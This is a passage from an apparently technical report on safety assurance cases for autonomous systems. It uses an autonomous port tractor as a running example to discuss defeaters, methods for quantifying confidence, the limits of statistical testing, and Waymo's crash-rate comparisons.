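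- Manageable: a group of minor doubts whose combined risk is still below the threshold.
- Negligible: doubts so trivial that even a large number do not matter.

### Arguing by elimination

Another method, now known as eliminative argumentation, starts with the reasons to doubt a case. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein based it on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. In this method, a successful test increases confidence only if it removes a particular reason for doubt.

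A defeater is a reason to doubt part of an assurance case, and there are three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a counter-example to a claim. If the claim is that an autonomous tractor stops for people, film of it driving at a kneeling worker would rebut it. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for instance because the trials used an earlier version of the detector. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the step from it to the claim. The trial results may be accurate, for example, but if everyone in the trials wore a high-visibility vest, they don't show that the tractor stops for people without one.

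Their worked example is the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. They identify six specific doubts about the claim, and the evidence removes four. They write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability. It is a count of the doubts removed, not the chance that the claim is true. The two remaining doubts are that the test users or the conditions of use may have been atypical. They rightly treat these doubts as more important than the score, because a count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one.

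Assurance 2.0 allows eliminative arguments but favours positive ones. Both depend on a complete list. For example, an eliminative argument that refutes every listed reason why a tractor might be unsafe shows that it is safe only if the list leaves no reason out. Engineers have used eliminative arguments on real systems, including the protection system for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX says it asks the engineer writing a case to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps the engineer find faults.

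### A separate argument about confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting the case into two arguments. The safety argument would contain only claims about the system and how it controls hazards. The confidence argument would explain why anyone should believe the safety argument, and assurance claim points would link the two. They thought mixing the two produced long, rambling arguments whose weaknesses readers could easily overlook.

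A claim point can be attached to an inference, an item of context or a piece of evidence. In the tractor case, these might be the step from the three subclaims to the top claim, the hazard list and the stopping-distance report. At each point, the developer has to show that there are grounds for the assertion, that they have identified the gaps in knowledge about it (which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits), and that the remaining gaps are too small to cause concern.

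Rushby thinks the split is a mistake. He thinks the reasons for believing a step belong in the explanation attached to it, and that only people who accept steps that are less than deductive see a need for a separate confidence argument. His arrangement makes it harder to skip a weak step. But confidence in a trained detector depends on a long trail of records about labels, cameras and software versions, which could obscure the main argument if they all appeared beside it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added claim points to GSN in 2021, along with a way to draw challenges to an argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* adds a third argument, about operation, which for the tractor could cover repainting the yard markings.

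### Visitors in dark jackets

Suppose an outside reviewer visits the yard one evening and sees lorry drivers getting out of their cabs in dark jackets. The developer's table of test conditions lists two kinds of clothing, a summer vest and a winter coat, both high-visibility. The reviewer attaches an undercutting defeater to the step from the trial results to the detection claim: "Unless the person is not wearing high-visibility clothing." This leaves both the detection claim and the top claim unsupported.

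The developer repeats the trials in ordinary clothes. With one kind of clothing instead of two, the table has 144 combinations, and 50 approaches for each make 7,200. The detector misses nobody in 6,600 of them. In the other 600, which take place in rain after dark, it misses nine people, or 1.5 per cent, so the defeater remains unresolved for those conditions. In most other conditions, the trials now cover visitors about as well as staff, although neither set is large enough to confirm a miss rate of one in 40,000.

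The importance of this doubt depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose 5 per cent of approaches to a person happen on wet nights, one person in ten is a visitor, and 40 per cent of visitors wear dark clothes. The share of approaches that end in a miss for this reason is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.015 = 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. This is more than the one in 40,000 that the developer allowed the detector for all causes combined, so the doubt is significant and needs to be resolved.

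The port agrees to give every visitor a vest at the gate, but this answer has its own defeater, because people put raincoats on over their vests when it rains. The port hands out high-visibility raincoats instead and records what visitors wear on wet nights. Two in 400 still wear dark outer clothing. The calculation becomes 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.015, or about one miss in 2.7 million approaches, which is 1.5 per cent of the detector's allowance. If the true proportion of visitors in dark clothing were three times as high, the share would still be below 5 per cent.

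The residual doubt about visitors who ignore the rule on a wet night is minor by itself. Ten doubts of this size would use 15 per cent of the allowance, and a hundred would use 150 per cent. The allowance also treats all injuries alike, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would have the developer consider the worst outcome, in which the tractor hits the visitor at full speed. Someone with the authority to accept the doubt must then do so knowingly. That acceptance should lapse when the figures behind it change. The miss rate of 1.5 per cent applies to one version of the detector, so the doubt will need reassessing after next month's retraining.

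### Does answering a doubt add confidence?

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt" and holds that it increases as people eliminate doubts. On this view, the new trials left the detection claim better supported than it was before the reviewer arrived. By contrast, Bloomfield and colleagues hold that refuting a defeater cancels the doubt and leaves the original case as it was. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise treats confidence as effectively the same as before once the developer has dealt with the defeaters.

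Both views have awkward consequences. If every answered doubt adds confidence, a developer can increase confidence by inventing weak doubts and answering them. If an answer only restores the confidence that the doubt removed, a case that hostile reviewers have examined for months deserves no more confidence than an identical case that nobody has questioned. Yet Bloomfield and colleagues themselves urge developers to search vigorously for doubts.

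Distinguishing belief from justification resolves much of the conflict. The developer was sure about the detector before the reviewer's visit and, for most conditions, became sure again after the new trials. The trials' 6,600 approaches gave that confidence a basis it had previously lacked where visitors were concerned. If the developer had answered only that the lorry drivers were in an area the tractor never enters, nobody would have learned anything new about the detector. A search that finds nothing can also justify more confidence, as Haugen's account allows, but only if it would probably have found a flaw that was there.

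### When may the search stop?

Goodenough and colleagues concede that people can always raise more doubts, including about the answers to earlier ones. They stop when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt is credible. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes one marker for this stopping point, an "Is OK" label for a reasoning step whose premise is equivalent to its conclusion. Hawkins and colleagues continue until no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence favours the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby stop when they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision, which lets a developer leave some questions open.

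Haugen, who works for the assurance company DNV, doubts that a case always reaches a point where its claims are self-evident. People may disagree about whether a claim is self-evident, and going further may not be worthwhile. Many treat compliance with an international standard as a natural place to stop, because a standard should reflect good industry practice. For AI, he notes, there may be no established practice for a standard to reflect, so the questioning may have to continue. He finds no universal threshold for accepting a claim, but wants less uncertainty where the risk of a wrong decision is higher.

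All these rules depend on someone's judgement of what is obvious, reasonable or important. A team that has never seen the yard on a wet night will run out of doubts early. Reviewers from different backgrounds can help, and so can lists of past doubts, such as *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which draws on published safety cases but has not yet been tested in user studies. If new reviewers or the tractor's cameras keep revealing significant doubts that nobody had listed, the search stopped too soon and the developer should resume it. A few months without new doubts are weaker evidence that the search was sufficient, because perhaps nobody was looking.

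### Keeping track of the doubts

A thorough search for objections to an assurance argument, known as defeaters, produces a long record, and engineers disagree about whether assessors should see it. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague's view that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". They also recognise that assessors may want to know whether the developer considered an objection, so their software can show or hide the defeaters.

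In *Defeater Cards* (June 2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues propose a standard form for recording each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for a good record. The form covers what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who examined it and with what expertise, when and where it applies, and how the developer has responded. It also has a version number and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

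The card about visitors in dark jackets would hold details that are hard to fit into a diagram, including the assumption that 5 per cent of approaches happen on wet nights and the events that should reopen the doubt, such as a retrained detector or a new rule at the gate. An engineer who joined a year later could read the card to find out why the port hands out raincoats.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a small drone and on a program encoded in DNA molecules. The drone's safety argument assumed that combining several sensors made it better at detecting other aircraft. Filling in the card exposed a weakness in this assumption, because badly calibrated sensors could reinforce one another's errors. But a complete card can still puzzle a reviewer. The drone's card gives no reason for treating delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaches of a two-second limit.

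The two trials suggest that the form can work in very different fields, though thorough records take time to write. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run user studies, so nobody knows whether the form helps reviewers find more flaws. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers omit, misclassify or selectively include doubts to make a case look robust. For example, the tractor's developer could file fifty cards about dirty lenses and loose cables but none about the visitors.

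## Can confidence in a case be given as a number?

The port manager deciding whether to use the tractor could read every defeater card and still wonder how likely the top claim is to be true. Safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes also giving decision-makers a probability.

Such a probability is a degree of belief, not a failure rate. If a reviewer has 0.95 confidence that the detector misses at most one person in 40,000, the 0.95 measures how strongly the reviewer believes that the miss rate is within that limit. Readers easily confuse the two. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of someone who hears "0.93 confidence" and concludes that the system has a 0.07 probability of failing.

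### Combining beliefs

Suppose reviewers have 0.95 confidence that the tractor detects people, 0.90 that it stops in time and 0.90 that it stays within its operational design domain. All three subclaims must hold. If they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change confidence in the others, the confidence that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.77.

They may not be independent. One crew might have taken all the measurements with the same faulty instrument, for example. If the reviewers don't know how the doubts are related, they can only work out limits. The three doubts are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. If no two subclaims can be false together, the doubts add up to 0.25 and the combined belief is 0.75. If the doubts overlap as much as possible, the total doubt is only 0.10 and the combined belief is 0.90. In general, for n subclaims with beliefs p₁ to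 pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These limits are known as Fréchet bounds. They leave out the step from the subclaims to the top claim, which was weak in the example of the trailer cutting the corner. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply the combined figure by the degree of belief that the subclaims are enough to establish the top claim. If that belief is 0.90, a combined figure of 0.77 falls to 0.69.

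A full case has many more subclaims. If twenty subclaims are independent and each has a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If their dependence is unknown, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. A result of 0.36 does not mean that the tractor is probably unsafe, because a false subclaim may do little harm. To reach 0.95 overall with independent subclaims, the reviewers would need to be about 0.997 confident in each one, and few people can tell that apart from 0.99. The developer could also raise the overall figure by merging subclaims, without changing the tractor.

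Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the beliefs in an argument's subclaims or adding up the doubts about them. They now use these methods only in special cases, because the resulting confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the argument's structure. They choose the formula according to why the argument has several subclaims. The table applies some of their formulas to the same three beliefs.

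| How three subclaims support the claim above | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, doubts never overlap | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) | 0.75 |
| All must hold, independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90) ÷ 3 | 0.92 |
| Each supports the same claim in a different way, with independent doubts | 1 − (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10) | 0.9995 |

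Only the first two rows suit the tractor, because it has to detect people, stop and stay in its domain. An analyst who picked the last row by mistake would turn a doubt of about one in four into one in 2,000, a bigger change than any plausible adjustment to the three beliefs would make.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The user supplies a probability for each statement that depends on no others. For every other statement, the user supplies a table giving its probability for each combination of true and false among the statements it depends on. Software then calculates the probability of the top claim and updates it when someone learns whether one of the statements is true.

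For the tractor, the user could add the statement that the instrument used in all the trials was accurate and give it a probability of 0.9. If the instrument was accurate, the beliefs in the three subclaims are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.95. If it was not, they are 0.68, 0.45 and 0.45. The weighted averages are still 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, but the belief that all three subclaims hold rises from 0.77 to 0.81 because they now tend to be true or false together. An inexpensive check of the instrument would raise that figure to 0.88 if the instrument was accurate or lower it to 0.14 if it was not.

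This small network needed seven numbers. A statement that depends on ten others needs a table with 1,024 (2¹⁰) rows, so some methods replace the table with a formula and a weight for each link. Drawing the arrows is also difficult, because an assurance argument shows what supports what but not when two subclaims rely on the same instrument. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that software cannot derive a useful network from the argument alone, and that someone who understands the dependencies has to draw it.

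### Dempster-Shafer theory

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these situations. For each item of evidence, the user divides a total of 1 between "the claim is true", "the claim is false" and "cannot tell". Balanced evidence might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while no evidence is 0, 0 and 1. The output is a range from belief, the share given to "true", up to plausibility, the share not given to "false".

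Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, rework an example in which two items of evidence support one claim about a hazard. An analysis of possible faults gets 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and test results get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The standard rule multiplies the shares, drops the combinations in which one item points to "true" and the other to "false", and scales up what is left:

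(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.66 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.81

The combined belief is higher than the belief from either item alone, which is reasonable if the two are independent. But the scaling also removes the disagreement between them (0.19 here), which a reviewer might have wanted to investigate. Researchers have proposed many other rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that the theory's details are unsettled.

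### Subjective logic

Subjective logic uses a similar division into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds a base rate, which is the probability someone would assign before seeing any evidence. The three shares can come from expert judgement or from counts. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against, the usual formulas are:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

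If the tractor halts at the yard boundary in nine of ten runs, the belief that it will halt is 0.75, the disbelief 0.08 and the uncertainty 0.17. After 900 halts in 1,000 runs, the belief is 0.90, the disbelief 0.10 and the uncertainty 0.002. The success rate is the same, but the second result rests on far more evidence. These counts suit a claim about the next run, but they would be a poor guide to the claim that the tractor reliably halts, because one unexplained failure could refute it.

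*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, May 2026) sets out how to apply this logic to a whole GSN diagram. Every goal, assumption and item of evidence gets an opinion, and every link gets a rule for passing opinions upwards. For each link, the analyst also states how far to believe the conclusion if its support is true and how far if it is false. This puts a number on the reasoning step, which simple multiplication leaves out. An assumption stays attached to a goal as a condition until the analyst includes it in the calculation. The analyst does this only once, to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

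The worked example has three items of evidence, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The top claim then has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even with perfect evidence, the belief reaches only 0.86, because each step of reasoning adds some uncertainty. One goal has no evidence, but this doesn't change the result because the goal only reinforces another one. A manager who saw only the 0.86 would not know that this evidence was missing.

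Herd and colleagues suggest recalculating confidence after each change to an AI system, which would suit a detector that the developer retrains every month. They acknowledge that several of their rules assume independent evidence, and that developers often break this assumption by calculating multiple measures from the same dataset or model.

### Counts and words

Baconian probability, the count of doubts removed, requires much less work from the user, who lists the doubts and decides which ones the evidence removes, without estimating a probability or assuming independence. But the count depends on how hard people have looked for doubts. Before the reviewer saw visitors in dark jackets, the tractor's case might have scored 18|18. Afterwards it would have scored 18|19, even though knowing about the problem had improved the case.

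Diemert and Weber's method, Certus, lets users describe their confidence in words such as "low" and "very high". Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range of values with blurred edges. In their illustration, "high" fully covers 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. Users then write rules for combining the words. In an example about adaptive cruise control, one rule caps confidence from source code inspection at "high", however good the inspection was. An assessor can read and dispute a rule like that more easily than a table of probabilities.

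Confidence expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Certus ties each word to a range, but the reader has to know the range. The tractor's 0.77 would count as "high" in the illustration, and a manager told only that confidence was high might not realize that the doubt was almost one in four.

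### Graydon and Holloway's tests

In 2016, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined twelve methods for quantifying confidence, drawn from fifteen papers. They published a journal version of the study in 2017. Five methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce the published example and then changed it in a way that should have an obvious effect, keeping the original weights and rules where they could. Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

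In six methods, good evidence in one place could hide bad evidence elsewhere. In one test case, a Dempster-Shafer method gave a score of 0.801 to the safety claim for a system with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the proof dealing with one hazard was worthless because someone had entered its premises incorrectly. The score fell only to 0.765. When they instead added operating records showing that a hazard occurred far more often than its limit allowed, the score was 0.777, and all three arguments were acceptable by the method's test.

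Three methods were sensitive to how the analyst had grouped the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence, and reported that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure appears to be an arithmetical error. The method averages over the hazards, and the average for the remaining three is 0.555. Dividing the total for those three by the original 21 gives 0.079. The objection still holds in a milder form, since regrouping the hazards should not change the score at all.

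Some faults were specific to one method. In a Bayesian method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent reduced confidence in safety only from 90 to 86 per cent. Another method judged a hazard list partly by whether there was information on its compilers' competence, so a list compiled by engineers with a documented record of incompetence could have earned top marks.

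Only two methods had any empirical support, one from an experiment with 31 students and the other from a survey of 21 experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Few of the papers explained how to turn a result into a decision, so a reader told "80 per cent" could not know whether that was enough. Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without strong and direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, nobody can plausibly justify relying on one of these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy. They did not claim that the underlying mathematics was wrong, but they warned that an untested number could do more harm than an untested verbal judgement because it looks more precise.

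### Replies

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, largely accepted the criticism and tried to repair the Bayesian approach. They traced some of the odd results to the earlier methods' need for users to estimate how likely the conclusion is if one of its premises is false. People can rarely estimate this reliably, and a generous estimate keeps belief in the conclusion high even when a crucial premise fails. Their model does without these estimates and calculates only a lower limit for belief, after checking that the safety case is well formed. They ran it on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples and got the results they expected. This shows that the known faults can be fixed, but they designed the model with those faults in mind, so the test could not show that its figures are accurate for other cases.

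Bloomfield and Rushby argue that most of the implausible results come from using one calculation for several purposes. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers deal with the defeaters and decide whether the argument is sound before anyone calculates a probability. A worthless proof for one hazard would stop the assessment at that stage, so the results for the other twenty could not hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the hazard list is complete. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90 per cent, the result is 89.9 per cent when confidence in the list is 99.9 per cent, and about 0.1 per cent when confidence in the list is 0.1 per cent.

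They dismiss regrouping the hazards as contrived, since a real argument usually divides naturally. Their use of weights is a better answer, because the score stays at 0.765 if the merged hazard carries the combined weight of the nineteen it replaced.

This reply is convincing about the particular examples, but it depends mostly on the reviewers' earlier judgement that the argument is sound. Reviewers who wrongly accept a subclaim will probably also give it a high probability. Averaging can still hide differences between subclaims that pass. Nineteen hazards at 0.99 and one at 0.80 average 0.98, so a manager needs to see the separate figures as well as the average.

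### How much work is it?

Practitioners often cite extra work as a reason for avoiding these methods. In June 2026, Diemert and Weber published the first model of that work in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. For an argument of about 350 nodes, close to the average of six published cases, they estimate 13 hours for Certus, 14 for a Bayesian method and 26 for a Dempster-Shafer method.

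The model estimates effort by multiplying the number of decisions a user has to make by an assumed time, five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about the argument. Diemert and Weber chose both times by intuition, without timing any analysts. They also assumed that software defaults would cover four steps in five. If users had to specify everything, Certus would need over 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the Bayesian method and 1,716 for the Dempster-Shafer method.

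The estimates depend most on the model's assumption that each judgement takes five minutes. At that rate, judging the 132 items of evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The Dempster-Shafer method takes twice as long, mainly because its users make two judgements about each item. An analyst who had just read a test report could probably make both in the same five minutes, which would cut that method's total from 26 hours to about 15. The ranking also deserves some caution because Diemert and Weber created Certus, and Diemert works for a company that sells assurance-case tools, as the paper discloses.

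Even 26 hours is short compared with the months of trials behind a case like the tractor's. If these estimates are roughly right, the time required is a weaker objection than the doubt about whether the results mean anything.

### What the manager can do with the figure

A number can show where more work would help. Raising belief in the tractor's detection from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the combined figure from 0.77 to 0.80, while raising belief in its stopping from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts it to 0.85. Such comparisons are fairly safe because they depend less on the exact inputs than the total does. The slides *Confidence Measures* recommend using probabilistic doubt to keep track of an argument's weak and strong parts, but not for overall decisions.

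The manager also needs to know what happens if the case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the probability that the case is right, R₁ is the risk if it is right, and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the tractor injures one person every 200,000 hours if the case is right and one every 20,000 hours if it is wrong. If P is 0.77, the overall risk is one injury in about 65,000 hours. Further trials that raised P to 0.90 would reduce the risk to one in about 105,000. A lower speed limit that reduced R₂ to one in 100,000 would reduce the overall risk to one in about 163,000 with P still at 0.77, so a manager who looked only at P would miss the better option.

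No calculation can include a doubt that nobody has raised. The reviewers could have given the detection subclaim a confidence of 0.95 the day before anyone noticed the visitors' dark jackets, and the calculation would not have revealed the problem. People can also use a number to override a warning. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

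Whether 0.77 is high enough depends on the harm at stake, the alternatives and who bears the risk. Knowing how accurate such figures have been in the past would help. Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether different analysts reach similar results for the same argument, and whether systems with lower scores go on to have more accidents. The first check is not enough, since a method that always answered "medium" would pass it. The second needs a large historical record, which is hard to assemble because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Without that record, the manager cannot tell whether claims rated at 0.77 are true about 77 times in 100.

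## How much can testing and operating experience show?

The port manager could put some tractors to work and count the injuries instead of relying on the reviewers' beliefs. A long period of operation without injuries would be evidence of safety, and anyone could check it against the port's records. A short calculation gives the length required.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tractor injures people at an average rate of p per hour, and every hour carries the same risk. The chance of one hour without an injury is 1 − p, so the chance of n such hours in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs a run so long that a tractor with a rate of p would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

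e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

The port's human-driven tractors injure about one person every 200,000 hours. To show that its autonomous tractors meet an easier target of one injury per 100,000 hours, the developer needs about 300,000 hours without an injury. One tractor running 5,000 hours a year would take 60 years to reach that total, and fifty would take 1.2 years. Showing that they match the human drivers would take 600,000 injury-free hours, or 2.4 years for the fifty.

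If one injury happens during the run, the developer needs a longer run. The chance of at most one injury in n hours is e^(−pn)(1 + pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn is about 4.74, so the total rises to about 474,000 hours. Strictly, the developer should choose between these tests in advance. If the developer plans for 300,000 hours but extends the run to 474,000 after an injury, the tractor gets two chances to pass, and a tractor exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

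The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that the claim is true, which the reviewers' figures described. Good tractors can also fail the test. One that injures a person every 200,000 hours on average is twice as safe as the target, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 hours without an injury.

The detector's own target is harder to confirm. Showing that it misses at most one person in 40,000 takes about 120,000 approaches without a miss. At one approach per tractor every ten hours, the fifty tractors would need 4.8 years. Staged trials are quicker, but the developer's original plan included only 14,400 approaches, about an eighth of the number needed.

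### Failures too rare to test for

Designers of an airliner's most critical systems commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this would take three billion hours, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at the levels such software needs.

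Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid the impractical amount of testing needed to show very low failure rates. The first uses reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the record of finding and fixing past ones, but these models also need too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. This calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found that experiments cannot justify this assumption at very low failure rates.

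For example, if the tractor's camera and laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000, and these misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million approaches. Checking that rate directly would take three million approaches, which is the test the developer hoped to avoid. The misses may also not be independent, because a sheet of plywood could hide a worker from both sensors at once.

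*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. It also points to an awkward position in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software while stating that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

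A period without failures supports only a modest claim about the future. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then saw t hours without a failure, should give only even odds on another t hours without one. A year without injuries is therefore weak evidence about the next fifty years, though it is some guide to the next one.

### How many miles for a car?

Road deaths fall between these extremes. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They used the 2013 rates for American drivers to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive to support three different claims.

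| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

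A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for the first figure on deaths and about 500 years for the last. The last row comes from this formula:

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ)]²

H is the human rate and λ is the rate the analyst expects for the cars. The two constants set the chance of wrongly crediting the cars with an improvement at 5 per cent, and the chance of missing a real one at 20 per cent. Because the difference between the rates is squared, confirming a small improvement takes far more miles than confirming a large one. A fleet with a death rate 5 per cent below the human rate would need to drive 215 billion miles to show it. By the same formula, a fleet that halved the death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion.

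Kalra and Paddock call these figures optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. But drivers leave many crashes unreported, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. In a mailing-list discussion of the estimate among safety engineers, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) added that a test fleet must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. For example, fifty tractors could complete 300,000 hours on quiet Sunday shifts without providing much evidence of how safely they would operate on a busier Monday morning.

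### What driverless fleets have recorded

RAND's hundred cars were more than any company was known to have in 2016. By the end of June 2026, the American company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five urban areas with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal after 56.7 million miles, describes the method.

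The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read operators' accounts of 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles. They kept 159 that happened on public roads under automated control and that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver inside.

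| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Comparison group | Local human drivers, weighted by district | 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas |
| Injury crashes per million miles, driverless | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction, with 95% interval | 82% (about 79 to 85) | 81% (68 to 89) |

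The interval for Waymo is calculated from its published rates and treats the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is wider. The two analyses' estimates of how often people have injury crashes differ by a factor of about 2.5. Waymo counts minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues would often exclude, and it raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. Both analyses still find almost the same reduction, which makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of either method.

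Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's rate for crashes of all severities was 0.32 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The evidence is thinner for rarer events. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, which puts Waymo's rate at 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars might have been much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of recording none.

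Waymo's later figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. Allowing for chance, that is a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. With so few crashes, each one affects the result, and Waymo leaves out any case whose police report it has not yet obtained. Its total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumed a fleet with no fatal crashes. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

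Injuries were lower partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it describes current traffic fairly but sets a low standard for a machine. The result applies only to Waymo. Cruise, General Motors' former driverless business, had 41 comparable crashes in the same study, but it did not publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

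The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on these streets is therefore strong. But most of it arrived after the cars had started carrying passengers, so it could not have informed the decision to let them start. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether each release is safe enough, and later checks that judgement against the crash record.

### Starting from prior evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything the developer knew before the test. Before a tractor enters the yard, reviewers have seen its design analyses, its trial results and perhaps the record of an earlier model. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results. But it normally requires a complete curve showing how likely the reviewers think each possible failure rate is, and few people could defend such a curve.

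Researchers at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to reduce what reviewers have to state. They might say only that they are 90 per cent confident that the tractor injures at most one person per million hours. The analyst considers every curve that fits this statement and uses the one least favourable to the claim. Here the worst curve puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly one injury per million hours, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the target of one per 100,000, where the claim is false but a long run without injuries is most likely to hide the fact. After n hours without an injury, confidence in the claim is at least:

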